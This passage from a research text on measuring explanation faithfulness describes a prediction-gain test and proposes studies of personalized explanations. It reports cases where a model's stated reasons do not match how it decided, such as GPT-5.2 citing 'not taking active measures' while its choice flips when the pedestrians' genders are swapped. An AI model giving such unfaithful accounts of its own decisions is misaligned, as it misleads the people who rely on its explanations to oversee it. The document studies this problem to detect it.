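A better test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed such a test for explanations that language models give of their own answers. A predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

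gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation corrects every mistake, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative number means it misleads. Five other language models served as predictors. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and found gains of 11% to 37%.

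In roughly 5% to 15% of the test's cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and explained that it was following a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, so its explanation, though reasonable-sounding, did not describe how it decided.

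To apply this test to personalization, researchers could learn each participant's preferences and then randomly assign participants to four groups. One group would see no explanation, one would see the standard explanation, and one would see explanations personalized for them. The fourth would see explanations personalized for somebody else, to control for individual fit. Everyone would predict the same model's outputs on the same changed inputs. Mayne and colleagues used a similar control. They replaced a model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer, and found that the model's own explanations helped more.

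The table gives invented results for three of the groups.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Standard | 72% | 0.30 |
| Personalized | 66% | 0.15 |

Here personalization has halved the benefit of the explanation, even if participants liked it. A study would need about 930 independent predictions per group to have the usual 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 72% and 66%. If each person makes 20 predictions, that means at least 47 people per group, and somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Several existing studies are at least this large.

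Language models should do the same prediction task as the participants. A personalized explanation may contain less information but be easier to understand, in which case the language models would do worse with it while people did better. That result would be a good argument for selective explanations, but the argument would not hold if people also did worse.

For the changed inputs, Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. They argue that random edits can produce unrealistic inputs, and that distant cases test the predictor's knowledge of the world more than the information in the explanation. Some inputs should be ones on which the model and the participant would disagree. Otherwise, an explanation that merely repeats the participant's beliefs could appear to help.

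The test should also include inputs for which seeing the hidden scores would change what a reader expects. In "A dull horror film", a reader who sees only "dull" in colour will expect the model's prediction to become positive if "beautiful" replaces "dull". The prediction stays negative with the invented scores of −0.5 for "horror" and +0.3 for "beautiful", and a reader who can see the score for "horror" has a good chance of predicting this. Replacing "dull" with "boring" would not distinguish the two explanations, because both readers would expect a negative prediction.

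The bail study shows why tests that use only realistic cases can miss an unfaithful explanation. The most trusted explanation agreed with the model about nearly all real defendants, so it would help people predict most outcomes correctly. But for two defendants who differ only in race or gender, it would predict the same decision, while the model might not. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for each changed feature, as Mayne and colleagues did, and look first at the features users had asked not to see.
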